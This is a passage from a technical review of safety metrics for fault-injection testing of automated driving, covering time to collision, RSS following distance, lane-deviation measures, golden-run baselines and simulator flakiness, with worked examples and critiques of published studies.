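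Very small closing speeds also cause problems for time to collision, as *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. At a gap of 30 m, the time to collision is 300 s if the gap is closing at 0.1 m/s, but undefined if it is opening at that speed. In a slow queue, a 1 m gap closing at 0.5 m/s gives an alarming 2 s, though light braking would remove the danger. *hia-gat* (2026), a system that predicts conflicts on freeways, calculates time to collision only above a closing speed of 0.5 feet per second (0.15 m/s), which removes the least stable values but would still include the 2 s value from the queue.

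At junctions, the usual calculation of time to collision fails for a different reason. If the program treats road users as points, their predicted paths may cross without both points reaching the crossing at exactly the same time, so the time to collision is infinite even for a near miss. One alternative is the time until the road users are closest to each other. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), a tool that looks for conflicts in traffic videos, calculates this time but calls it time to collision. For a cyclist who will pass half a metre in front of the car, it returns a finite time although no collision is due. The tool uses the value only as supporting evidence, which is sensible.

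### When the speeds are changing

A constant speed is a poor assumption once somebody brakes. If the closing speed is $u$ and it is increasing at a constant rate $w$, the vehicles meet when $d = ut + \tfrac{1}{2}wt^2$, so

$$t = \frac{-u+\sqrt{u^2+2wd}}{w}$$

If the van in the example brakes at 2 m/s² and the ego vehicle doesn't react, the time to collision falls from 6 s to 3.5 s. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* lists this case as "potential time to collision". The formula holds only until the van stops, because continued deceleration after that would mean the van was reversing.

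*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula in FADE, a tool that injects camera and lidar faults. In each direction, the formula adds the distance divided by the relative speed to the relative speed divided by the relative acceleration. Both terms are in seconds, but their sum isn't the time to collision. For the braking van, the formula gives 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 s if closing speeds and accelerations are counted as positive, and −3.5 s if the signs are used as printed.

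The error grows as the acceleration shrinks. If the van brakes at 0.1 m/s², the correct answer is 5.7 s, close to the constant-speed value. The printed formula gives 56 s, or 44 s with the printed signs. The formula also takes the smaller of the lengthwise and sideways times, but vehicles collide only when they overlap in both directions at once. A car about to draw level with another in the next lane could therefore be counted as an imminent collision.

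This probably does limited harm to FADE's findings. Tian and colleagues use the value to guide their search for dangerous faults. They identify safety violations with separate checks, including one for collisions. If the code matches the printed formula, the search may have missed some dangerous faults, but the formula wouldn't have produced false reports of collisions.

### Headway time

Headway time is how long the ego vehicle would take to reach the place where the vehicle in front is now:

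$$\text{THW} = \frac{d}{v_e} = \frac{30}{20} = 1.5\ \text{s}$$

Time headway is defined whenever the ego vehicle is moving, so it covers the case that time to collision misses. For the two cars 1 m apart at 30 m/s, it is 0.03 s. Authorities in several countries base recommendations and fines on it, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*. The German rule that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h gives a time headway of 1.8 s at any speed. By that rule, the ego vehicle in the example should be 36 m behind the van.

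Headway time ignores the speed of the vehicle in front. It is 1.5 s whether the van is travelling at 15 m/s or has broken down in the lane, but in the second case the ego vehicle needs 50 m to stop and has only 30 m.

Published values also depend on where the gap is measured from. Some traffic engineers measure from one front bumper to the next, which includes the leading vehicle's length and would raise the example to 1.75 s for a 5 m van. In SUMO, according to documentation from DLR, the German aerospace centre, drivers try to keep a time gap measured from the leader's rear bumper to a point ahead of the follower's front bumper. If that point is 2.5 m ahead, the example falls to 1.38 s.

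### The minimum following distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS specifies how far back a careful driver should stay, which none of the previous measures does directly.

RSS imagines a bad but plausible sequence. The front car suddenly brakes at up to $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. For a response time $\rho$, the rear car does the wrong thing and accelerates at up to $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$. It then brakes at no less than $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars don't collide:

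$$d_{\min} = \left[v_e\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max,\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_e+\rho\,a_{\max,\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}\right]_+$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

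Comparing the final positions is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore at the beginning or the end.

Intel suggests the braking values used here, a response time of 1 s and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s² as a conservative starting point. The ego vehicle in the example then needs 20 + 1.8 + 69.0 − 14.1 = 76.7 m but has 30 m. Most of the result comes from the assumptions about the ego vehicle. It would need 55.9 m if it didn't accelerate during the response time, or 42.2 m if it did accelerate but could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s². Assuming that the van brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² adds less than 3 m.

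When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, both have to stop, so RSS adds their stopping distances. An ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s in its correct lane and an oncoming car at 15 m/s need 173 m between them. This assumes a 1 s response time for both cars and Intel's braking value of 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle, which is allowed to brake more gently than the other car because it is in its correct lane.

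In RSS, a gap shorter than the safe distance is a dangerous situation, in which the rear car must brake after its response time, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car neither reverses nor brakes harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer-checked proof to confirm the result for motion along the lane.

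That proof doesn't carry over to fault injection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit RSS to the safety of driving decisions when hardware and software work without error, and an injected fault violates that condition. A car that has lost sight of the van won't respond within a second. But a tester can still calculate $d_{\min}$ from the simulator's true positions and speeds and see how far the gap fell short of it. Intel notes that its RSS software is built into the Apollo driving system and the CARLA simulator. The version in Apollo's planner relies on Apollo's own perception of the road, which a fault may have corrupted.

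Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because overly cautious values would stop traffic from flowing. If the car in front were assumed to have unlimited braking, for example, every car ahead would count as a stationary obstacle. IEEE (2022), the engineering association, addressed part of this problem in its standard 2846, which lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. For a car following another, one of these is a limit on how hard the vehicle in front may brake. In a presentation on the draft, IEEE cites a German regulation that sets this limit at 10 m/s². However, the standard doesn't provide a pass threshold for tests, and according to IEEE's working-group page, it doesn't cover perception errors or guarantee safety.

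Even fault-free driving can fall short of the RSS distance. In golden runs of one of DriveFI's freeway scenarios, the median smallest gap was 16 m. With Intel's values and both vehicles at the same speed, a 16 m gap satisfies RSS only below about 5.7 m/s, or 20 km/h. A tester who attributes every shortfall to the fault would probably include some caused by the system's normal driving style.

### The measures side by side

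The table applies the measures to the example and to the two situations from the start of the section. The van is stationary in the fast approach. The safety potential uses the current gap as $d_{\text{safe}}$, and the required deceleration assumes that the van keeps its speed.

| Measure | Queue: 1 m, both stationary | Example: 30 m, 20 and 15 m/s | Fast approach: 8 m, 20 and 0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
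| Stopping distance | 0 m | 54.7 m | 54.7 m |
| Safety potential | +1 m | −20 m | −42 m |
| Time to collision | Undefined | 6 s | 0.4 s |
| Headway time | Undefined | 1.5 s | 0.4 s |
| RSS minimum distance | 3.3 m | 76.7 m | 90.8 m |
| Required deceleration | 0 m/s² | 0.42 m/s² | 25 m/s² |

The fast approach counts as an emergency under every measure except stopping distance, which needs a gap to compare with. The measures give different results for the example because they make different assumptions about the van. Very gentle braking is enough if the van keeps its speed, but if it brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle must immediately brake at 4.5 m/s². Even the gap in the queue is too small under RSS, which allows for the ego vehicle accelerating by mistake. In that case, RSS only requires that the car not set off yet.

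Most of these measures are decades old and still standard. *Ozone* (2026), a software platform for transport research, lists time to collision and required deceleration among the widely used ones. It also lists post-encroachment time, which suits crossings and needs no prediction. If a cyclist clears the crossing point 0.8 s before the car reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 s. *Ozone* also includes time exposed time to collision, which adds up how long time to collision stayed below a chosen limit and so distinguishes a momentary dip from five seconds of tailgating.

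Newer measures try to learn normal gaps from traffic data. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the distance, angle and relative speed between two road users to estimate how unusual their spacing is for the circumstances. This works in every direction, not just along a lane. But the model's average error was 6.4 m, which is large for judging whether a fault brought the car within 1 m of a van.

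### Choosing faults with one measure and scoring runs with another

DriveFI uses safety potential to choose which faults to inject, but scores the finished runs by min-CIPO and max-LK, which are plain distances. Using different measures is reasonable because the two tasks have different requirements.

Choosing a fault to inject requires predicting its effect before running the simulation, and distance alone changes too slowly for that. If a throttle fault adds 3 m/s² of acceleration for one sensor interval of 0.133 s, the gap at the end of the interval is only 2.7 cm smaller than it would have been. But the ego vehicle is 0.4 m/s faster, and its stopping distance has grown from 50 m to 52 m. The safety potential, which accounts for stopping distance, therefore changes about 75 times as much as the gap, and a program can calculate it without simulating the rest of the drive.

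The smallest gap records what happened during the run, so it doesn't depend on an assumed deceleration or a guess about the van. It also provides a check on the choice of faults. If DriveFI had scored its runs by safety potential too, a mistake in the braking model would have affected both the choice of faults and the assessment of their effects, and the results could have looked consistent while being wrong.

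If testers log speeds and accelerations as well as positions, they can calculate any of these measures after the run instead of choosing one in advance. They can also repeat the calculation assuming weaker brakes or a slower response to see whether the verdict changes.

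## Lane deviation

To measure sideways position, a tester finds the point on the lane's centre line closest to the ego vehicle's reference point. The lateral offset is the distance between the two points, with a sign for the side:

$$e(t) = \mathbf{n}(t)\cdot\big(\mathbf{p}(t)-\mathbf{c}(t)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the position of the reference point, $\mathbf{c}$ is the closest point on the centre line, and $\mathbf{n}$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing left across the lane. The offset is positive when the vehicle is left of centre. Lane deviation is its size without the sign, and max-LK is the largest lane deviation in a run:

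$$\text{max-LK} = \max_{t_0 \le t \le t_1} |e(t)|$$

Lane deviation has other names. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) calls it cross-track error and counts a test as failed when the error exceeds a chosen limit. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) calls it maximum lateral position and uses it to judge driving quality.

On real roads, *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on commercial lane-keeping systems, calculates the offset from the distances to the left and right lane lines, which a camera device on the windscreen estimates. The offset is half the sum of these distances, with those to the left counted as negative. If the left line is at −1.45 m and the right one is at 2.05 m, the car is 0.30 m left of centre. In a fault-injection test, the centre line should come from the simulator's map, just as the simulator provides the positions for closest-approach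 distance.

The sign of the deviation is worth storing even though max-LK drops it. Where traffic drives on the right, deviating a metre to the left can be more dangerous than deviating a metre to the right, because it may put the car in front of an oncoming truck rather than on an empty hard shoulder. *EPSM* (2025), a safety measure for perception software, accounts for this by including the impact speed of a possible head-on collision when the detected lane extends into an oncoming one.

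### When the car reaches the line

Suppose a car of width $W$ drives parallel to a lane of width $L$. The side of the car is $W/2$ from its centre, and the line is $L/2$ from the lane centre, so the car reaches the line when

$$|e| = \frac{L-W}{2}$$

For a 1.9 m car in a 3.5 m lane, this is 0.80 m, which is also the displacement at which Jha and colleagues count the ego vehicle as crossing out of its lane. The result changes a lot with the vehicle and the road:

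| Vehicle | 3.5 m lane | 2.75 m lane |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.9 m wide | 0.80 m | 0.425 m |
| Truck, 2.55 m wide | 0.475 m | 0.10 m |

An offset of 0.5 m can leave a car 0.30 m inside a wide lane but put a truck over the line. Testers who compare different roads or vehicles should log the remaining distance to the line as well as the offset.

The limit also depends on which part of the car has to reach the line. Counting the mirrors lowers it from 0.79 m to 0.69 m for a Tesla Model Y in a 3.5 m lane. *Time to Line Crossing for Lane Departure Avoidance* (Mammar, Glaser and Netto, 2006) measures from the front tyres. The test car's left and right tyres are 1.40 m apart, so in a 3.5 m lane a tyre reaches the line at an offset of 1.05 m.

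### The angle of the car

A car that is leaving its lane usually points slightly outwards, which puts its front corner further out than its centre. If the car has turned left by an angle $\psi$ relative to the lane, and its front corner is a distance $\ell$ ahead of the reference point, the left front corner is at

$$e_{\text{corner}} = e + \ell\sin\psi + \frac{W}{2}\cos\psi$$

Mammar and colleagues use the same geometry to locate the front tyres. With $\ell$ = 3 m and an angle of 3 degrees, the second term is 0.16 m, and the third term changes by only about a millimetre. The front corner therefore reaches the line at an offset of 0.64 m instead of 0.80 m. At an offset of 0.70 m, the corner is already 6 cm over the line, although ignoring the angle would give a clearance of 10 cm.

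The correction depends on the reference point. At 3 degrees it is 0.13 m for a Model Y measured from the centre of its bounding box and 0.20 m from its rear axle. For a truck whose front corner is 8 m ahead of the reference point, it is 0.42 m, almost all of the 0.475 m available in a 3.5 m lane.

Adding 0.16 m to every max-LK would be wrong, however, because a car at its largest offset has stopped moving outwards and is roughly parallel to the lane. Suppose a car weaves 0.75 m to each side, completing a cycle every four seconds. At 20 m/s, its angle to the lane peaks at 3.4 degrees as it passes the middle, so max-LK understates how far out the front corner goes by only about 2 cm. At 5 m/s, the same weaving requires much larger angles, and the difference is about 27 cm. The safest method is to calculate the positions of all four corners at every time step and take the largest offset. This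 also covers a car that is steering back, when a rear corner may be the furthest out.

*Grounding What Shapes the Plan* similarly uses the vehicle's outline, counting a car as off the road when the outline touches a road edge and is not fully inside the lane area. When it compares predicted paths with recorded ones, it averages the error over the car's four corners, so a car in the right place but at the wrong angle still has a nonzero error.

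### Which line to measure from

A tester can measure deviation from the lane centre, from the driving system's planned path, or from the golden trajectory, which is the car's path in a golden run. The table shows the largest deviation from each reference in five invented runs. In these runs, the car follows its plan exactly, and "lane centre" means the centre of the nearest lane.

| Run | Lane centre | Planned path | Golden trajectory |
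|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lane change, 1 s later than in the golden run | 1.75 m | 0 m | 0.7 m |
| Bend cut by 0.4 m, as in the golden run | 0.4 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Turn at an unmarked intersection, 0.5 m wider than in the golden run | Undefined | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| Swerve of 1.5 m around a pedestrian, as in the golden run | 1.5 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Fault hides the same pedestrian and the car drives straight on | 0 m | 0 m | 1.5 m |

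The planned path is a poor reference for measuring deviation under most faults. If a fault shifts the plan sideways by a metre and the car follows the shifted plan perfectly, the deviation is zero. Distance from the plan measures how well the controller works, so it can reveal a steering fault but not an error in perception or planning.

Lane changes distort deviation measured from the lane centre. The offset rises to half the lane width at the line and then changes sign as the next lane becomes the nearest, so every completed lane change in 3.5 m lanes gives a maximum of 1.75 m, or 3.5 m if the offset is always measured from the original lane. Measuring from the golden trajectory avoids this, but the result depends on when the manoeuvre starts. A car that moves 3.5 m sideways in 5 s covers 0.7 m each second, so starting a second late produces a 0.7 m deviation that may be harmless.

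Delays matter much more if the tester compares positions in the two runs at the same moment. On a straight road at 20 m/s, a car running half a second late is 10 m from its golden position even though it follows the same path. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) avoids this by measuring sideways from the nearest point of the reference path and reporting the distance ahead or behind separately.

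Drivers often cut bends, and a driving system may do the same even when no fault has been injected. According to *MORE* (2026), the NAVSIM v2 benchmark for driving software allows for this by dropping the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver's recorded path broke it too. This also excuses a justified swerve, but the size of the violation no longer matters. If the human strayed just beyond the limit, the benchmark would excuse a car that strayed a metre further. Subtracting the golden trajectory keeps that extra metre in the measurement.

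An unmarked intersection may have no lane to measure deviation from. A simulator's map can contain invisible lanes across the intersection, but these overlap, so the tester has to specify the route. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), NAVSIM v2 leaves intersections out of its lane-keeping score. This exclusion could hide important faults, since Jha and colleagues found the ego vehicle vulnerable to lane and steering faults in turns where it had no vehicle to follow.

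Measuring deviation from the lane centre is most seriously misleading when a pedestrian steps into the road, because a car that correctly swerves shows a large deviation while one that stays in the centre and hits the pedestrian shows none. Measuring from the golden trajectory, the path of the fault-free run, corrects this if that run includes the swerve and the pedestrian steps out at the same time and place in both runs. If the pedestrian steps out later, the safe path may be different. The golden trajectory can also be a poor one, so distance from it shows that the fault changed the drive but not whether the change was dangerous. It makes sense to record deviations from both the lane centre and the golden trajectory, and to read them alongside closest-approach distance.

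### Weaving

Max-LK depends on a single moment, so it can miss a fault that makes the car weave slightly more all the time. Drug researchers measure weaving by the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP), which is the typical distance of the car from its own average position:

$$\text{SDLP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(e_i-\bar e)^2}$$

*Psychoactive Medication and Traffic Safety* traces the standard road test in that review to the 1980s and counts more than 50 studies that have used it. Volunteers drive 100 km on a highway while a roof camera records their lane position. In *On-the-road driving performance after use of the antihistamines mequitazine and l-mequitazine*, the researchers sampled this position four times a second, removed overtaking, and combined the variances of successive 5 km segments. An average increase of 2.4 cm over placebo is comparable to the effect of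 a blood alcohol concentration of 0.5 mg/ml. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in max-LK.

The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) does not detect a constant error, so a car that drives a steady metre left of centre has an SDLP of zero. Intentional lane changes inflate SDLP. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* reports an SDLP of about 1.4 m over 40-second periods of overtaking, mostly because the drivers changed lanes. *Driving performance and ocular activity following acute administration of 10 mg methylphenidate* excludes overtaking for this reason and uses only straight stretches of road.

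### Time to line crossing

Godthelp, Milgram and Blaauw (1984) developed time to line crossing, the time a vehicle needs to reach either edge of its lane if the driver doesn't correct the steering. Standardland's terminology entry *TTLC* gives the simplest calculation, which divides the distance to the line by the speed of approach. A car 0.5 m from the line and drifting towards it at 0.3 m/s would cross it in about 1.7 s.

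This calculation assumes a constant sideways speed. In driving experiments, *A comparison of different ways to approximate time-to-line crossing (TLC)* found that the calculation estimated the smallest values poorly, while a method that allowed for the car's curved path worked well. Mammar and colleagues also allow for a constant sideways acceleration. Their formula is the same as the one for time to collision with a changing closing speed, but uses the distance to the line instead of the gap between the vehicles.

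If the drifting car accelerates towards the line at 0.1 m/s², it reaches the line in 1.4 s instead of 1.7 s. If it accelerates away from the line at that rate, it stops drifting after 0.45 m and never reaches the line, yet the simple calculation still gives 1.7 s because it ignores acceleration.

The difference is greatest in bends. Suppose a fault holds the wheels straight as a car enters a bend of 200 m radius at 20 m/s, with 0.80 m between its side and the outer line. The car's sideways speed is zero at first, so the simple calculation, distance divided by sideways speed, gives an infinite time to reach the line. But the road curves away from the car at 20²/200 = 2 m/s², and the car crosses the line in about 0.9 s.

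### Time outside the lane and lane-invasion events

Another option is to add up how long any part of the vehicle is outside its lane. NAVSIM v2 uses a related rule, which *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes in full. A run fails if the car stays more than 0.5 m from the centre of its route for 2 s. The time count stops in intersections. Outside intersections, it resets as soon as the car comes back within 0.5 m.

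The rule allows brief corrections, but it can also pass erratic driving. A car that weaves a metre to each side every 3.5 s passes because it spends only about 1.2 s at a time beyond 0.5 m, even though a 1.9 m wide car would cross both lines of a 3.5 m wide lane in every cycle.

*scenoRITA* (2021), a program that generates test scenarios, flags a lane change as unsafe if it takes longer than about 5 s. The time limit catches a car that straddles two lanes, which can't be distinguished from a car changing lanes normally by maximum offset alone.

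Simulators may also report lane crossings directly. CARLA's *LaneInvasionSensor.cpp* compares the four corners of the vehicle's bounding box between successive frames and creates an event if any corner has crossed a marking. The event contains the time, the vehicle's position and the markings crossed, but not how far the vehicle went over or for how long. One excursion can create four events, because the front and rear corners cross the line separately on the way out and again on the way back, while a car that stays over the line for the whole recording creates none. CARLA's *Sensors reference* also warns that differences between the road data and the visible map can create events for lines that aren't visible.

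### Two runs with the same maximum

Suppose a 1.9 m car drives at 20 m/s for a minute in a 3.5 m lane, with oncoming traffic to its left. In one run, a fault jerks the car 1 m to the left and the driving system brings it back, all within 3 s. In another, the car takes 5 s to drift 1 m left, stays there for 20 s and takes 5 s to return. Assuming smooth movements and ignoring the angle of the car, the measures are as follows:

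| Measure | Brief jerk | Long drift |
|---|---|---|
| Max-LK | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| SDLP | 0.13 m | 0.47 m |
| Time with the side of the car over the line | 0.9 s | 23 s |
| Sideways speed on reaching the line | 0.84 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| NAVSIM v2 lane-keeping rule | Pass | Fail |
| CARLA lane-invasion events | 4 | 4 |

The car travels about 18 m with its side over the line in the first run and 460 m in the second, so it is much more likely to meet an oncoming vehicle in the second. But the jerk in the first run gives a driver alongside less time to react. Neither max-LK nor the number of events distinguishes the two runs.

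Researchers who model normal driving use several measures together. *A Two-Level Stochastic Model for the Lateral Movement of Vehicles* (2024) compares real and artificial traces on ten measures, including the maximum, mean, standard deviation, range and rate of change. A fault-injection study probably needs fewer measures.

### TIARA

*Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj et al., 2026) studies how bit flips affect two functions that control a car's position in its lane. Lane centring keeps the car in the middle of the lane, while emergency lane keeping steers it back when it is about to leave. Both use YOLOP, a neural network that detects lane lines in camera images. A controller then turns the steering wheel according to the offset detected at a point ahead of the car.

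The TIARA method has two steps. The first step flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights, one at a time, and used three still images per scenario to measure how far the detected lane centre moved. The largest errors were 0.041 m on a straight road, 0.50 m on a winding road and 1.30 m when another vehicle changed lanes nearby. The second step ran the 1,000 most damaging faults for each scenario in a 23 s closed-loop simulation. Simulating every fault this way would have taken over 264,000 hours.

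The nine scenarios combined the three road situations with daylight, night and rain. Hegde and colleagues defined five vehicle-level measures: lane keeping, lateral deviation, lateral acceleration, steering wheel angle, and equivalent acceleration, which reflects passenger comfort. They counted a lateral acceleration or steering angle as critical if it exceeded 1.5 times the fault-free value. For lane centring, the table shows the share of runs with critical lateral acceleration and the number of faults that made the car change lanes.

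| Conditions | Straight | Winding | Other vehicle | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1.2% | 6.5% | 44.4% | 2 |
| Night | 2% | 3.1% | 66% | 3 |
| Rain | 7.6% | 39.7% | 44.8% | 9 |

Very few of the disturbances pushed the car out of its lane. At night with another vehicle nearby, 70.2% of faults produced a critical steering angle, yet the night runs included only three lane changes. Hegde and colleagues attribute this to the controller, which corrected most errors. In one run, a fault raised the steering angle to 45 times its fault-free value. The offset peaked at about 15 times its fault-free value 2.4 s after the disturbance began, and the controller then corrected most of it.

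The reported share of faults that caused critical failures, 0.2% to 0.9%, matches the number of lane changes divided by 1,000, but each weather condition had 3,000 runs. If the counts cover all three road situations, as the layout of the published results suggests, the rates are 0.07% in daylight, 0.1% at night and 0.3% in rain. The faults were chosen for their large effect, so neither set of rates can be used to estimate the danger from a random bit flip.

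The acceleration results are also hard to interpret. In daylight with another vehicle nearby, the fault-free maximum was only 0.06 m/s², so anything above 0.09 m/s² counted as critical. On the winding road, the car reached 0.27 m/s² even without a fault. The largest lateral acceleration was 13.94 m/s², although the lane-centring tests ran at 12 km/h. Turning on a 5 m radius at that speed requires only 2.2 m/s², so the peak was probably a momentary spike. Lateral offset is less sensitive to such spikes because a car needs time to move sideways.

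In TIARA, Hegde and colleagues define lateral deviation relative to the detected centre line. A fault can move that line, so a car that follows it may leave its real lane while its measured deviation stays small. Their lane-keeping measure avoids this problem by using a predefined or reference trajectory instead. But they summarise the lane-centring runs by steering, acceleration and lane changes, so a car that drifted to within 5 cm of the lane boundary counts the same as one that stayed in the middle.

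In the emergency lane-keeping tests, the car travelled at 60 km/h and drifted right at 0.3 m/s. The function was meant to intervene when a front corner came within 0.5 m of the line, about 1.7 s before the corner would reach it. Two of the high-impact faults and none of the low-impact ones made the car leave its lane, because the network misjudged the lane centre and the controller failed to steer back. Hegde and colleagues calculate the corner's position from the offset and the widths of the car and lane, without mentioning the car's angle to the lane. At this drift speed the angle is only about 1 degree, so leaving it out would shift the calculated position of a corner 3 m ahead of the reference point by about 5 cm.

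They also repeated ten lane-centring faults on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, with the network on an Nvidia Jetson board. The five high-impact faults caused two lane changes, as in simulation, and the five low-impact faults caused none. The average steering effort after high-impact faults was 0.63 rad on the rig, compared with 0.53 rad in simulation. Ten faults are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the agreement suggests the lane departures weren't peculiar to the simulation.

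## The golden run as a baseline

A max-LK of 0.6 m may be the effect of a fault, or the ego vehicle may deviate that much on the same bend without one. To find out, testers compare it with the max-LK of a golden run, which is an estimate of how the injected run would have gone without the fault. The estimate is good only if the fault is the sole difference between the two runs.

### What has to stay the same

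Five things need to match:

- The scenario, which includes the map, route, weather, starting positions and speeds, and the rules that govern other traffic.
- The software, including the driving system, its network weights, the simulator and the graphics driver.
- The random seeds, which are the numbers that start each random-number generator and so determine everything it produces.
- The timing, meaning the simulator's time step, the sensor rates and the speed of the computer.
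- The injector's overhead, which is the extra computing time that the injection tool uses.

Other traffic should follow the same rules in both runs, but not necessarily make the same movements. If a fault makes the ego vehicle brake hard, the car behind should brake too, even though it didn't in the golden run. If the simulator instead replayed that car's movements from the golden run, the car could hit the ego vehicle when a normal driver would have avoided the collision.

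A shared seed doesn't always give both runs the same traffic. Suppose a simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, and a fault delays the ego vehicle long enough for one more car to enter the map. That car uses up the next few numbers, so every later driver behaves differently. A separate seed for each road user prevents this.

The injector can affect the drive even when it corrupts nothing. If the driving system needs 80 ms per camera frame with the injector attached and 50 ms without it, an ego vehicle at 20 m/s travels another 0.6 m before it reacts. In the golden run, the injector should therefore stay attached and perform every step, but write back the original value. For a camera fault, the tester can send the images through the same corruption code with the corruption strength set to zero.

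### Normal driving can be unsafe

A golden run shows what the system does without injected faults, which may still be dangerous. It differs from ground truth, which is the real state of the simulated world in any given run, such as the true position of every car. It also differs from a safety specification, which sets out what the vehicle ought to do, such as keep the RSS distance.

Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, made 120 golden runs with a neural network that drives from a single front camera. The car completed 96 of them, collided in 19 and ran out of time in five. They then repeated the runs while altering the camera images with methods designed to mislead neural networks. The table shows the golden runs and two of these attacks, with 30 runs per route for each.

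| Route | Golden runs completed | Collisions in golden runs | Collisions with HopSkipJump | Collisions with Spatial Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01-v1 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Town02-v1 | 26 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Town01-v2 | 28 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Town02-v2 | 15 | 13 | 26 | 11 |

Spatial Transformation, which rotates and shifts the image, led to 18 collisions in 120 runs. The golden runs had 19, so this count doesn't show that the attack made driving less safe. The baseline also has to come from the same route. HopSkipJump led to 13 collisions in 30 runs on Town01-v2, where the golden runs had two. The same count would be normal on Town02-v2, where the golden runs also had 13.

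The same paper compares runs with injected faults to golden runs on different route configurations. Piazzesi and colleagues corrupted random network weights in runs on configurations v3 and v4, for which the paper gives no golden runs. The car completed 16 of 20 runs, and 16 of 20 again when they allowed values ten times as large. They call this close to the golden runs, which also had a completion rate of 80%. But completion in the published golden runs ranged from 50% to 93% depending on the route, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

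Piazzesi and colleagues fixed the seed that places vehicles and pedestrians, but used six kinds of weather. The spread among their golden runs therefore reflects both the weather and any variation between identical runs.

### Why identical runs differ

A simulator is non-deterministic if the same inputs and seeds can produce different drives. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics computation, image rendering and concurrency as sources of non-determinism. In a concurrent program, several threads, or sequences of instructions, run at once, and the operating system decides when each one runs. A planner may therefore read an obstacle's position just before an update in one run and just after it in the next.

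Arithmetic can add to the variation. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU divides long sums among many threads, and if it combines their partial sums in a different order, the last digits can change.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin suspect that rounding of this kind contributes to nondeterminism, along with code that schedules tasks by the real clock instead of simulated time. They didn't isolate the effect of either. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes the sources of nondeterminism as generally unknown and difficult to control.

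Closed-loop driving corrects many small differences but enlarges others, particularly when the driving system or another driver has to choose between two actions. Suppose a traffic light turns yellow when the ego vehicle is almost exactly at the shortest distance at which it would still stop. A difference of one centimetre can then determine whether it brakes or drives on. Ten seconds later, a car that braked from 15 m/s at 4 m/s² is more than 120 m behind one that kept its speed, and the two meet different traffic from then on.

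Osikowicz and colleagues found similar differences between runs of the same scenario on a simulated motorway. In one run, a car on the right accelerated past the ego vehicle and cut in, causing a severe collision that ended the trip. In another, the car changed lanes while still behind the ego vehicle, and the collision was mild enough that the ego vehicle completed its route. Ten runs of this scenario produced six different outcomes.

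### How often the result changes

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 short CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data. In 96 scenarios, or 43.6%, the count of at least one kind of rule violation differed between runs. Of these, 46 had three or more distinct outcomes.

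They also compared the recorded sensor data and commands step by step, and found that the average similarity of two runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. Small differences can produce a figure this low, because the measure multiplies the similarities of all the steps. At 20 steps a second, with one observation and one command per step, 12 seconds involve 480 factors. If each were 99.5%, the product would be 9%.

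The first difference usually appeared within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario. The paper's general rule for telling differences caused by the simulator from those caused by the driving system reverses the two, but its results use the correct version.

MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was far more repeatable. Only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, and similarity was still 95.4% after two minutes. The driving system and the scenarios were also simpler, so the simulator may not fully explain the difference.

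Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured distance and lane keeping separately. They ran each test ten times and counted the tests whose verdict changed.

| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Verdict on distance to other cars changed | Verdict on lane keeping changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
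| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 100 | 4% | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 74.4% | 66.9% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | Not measured | 0.9% |

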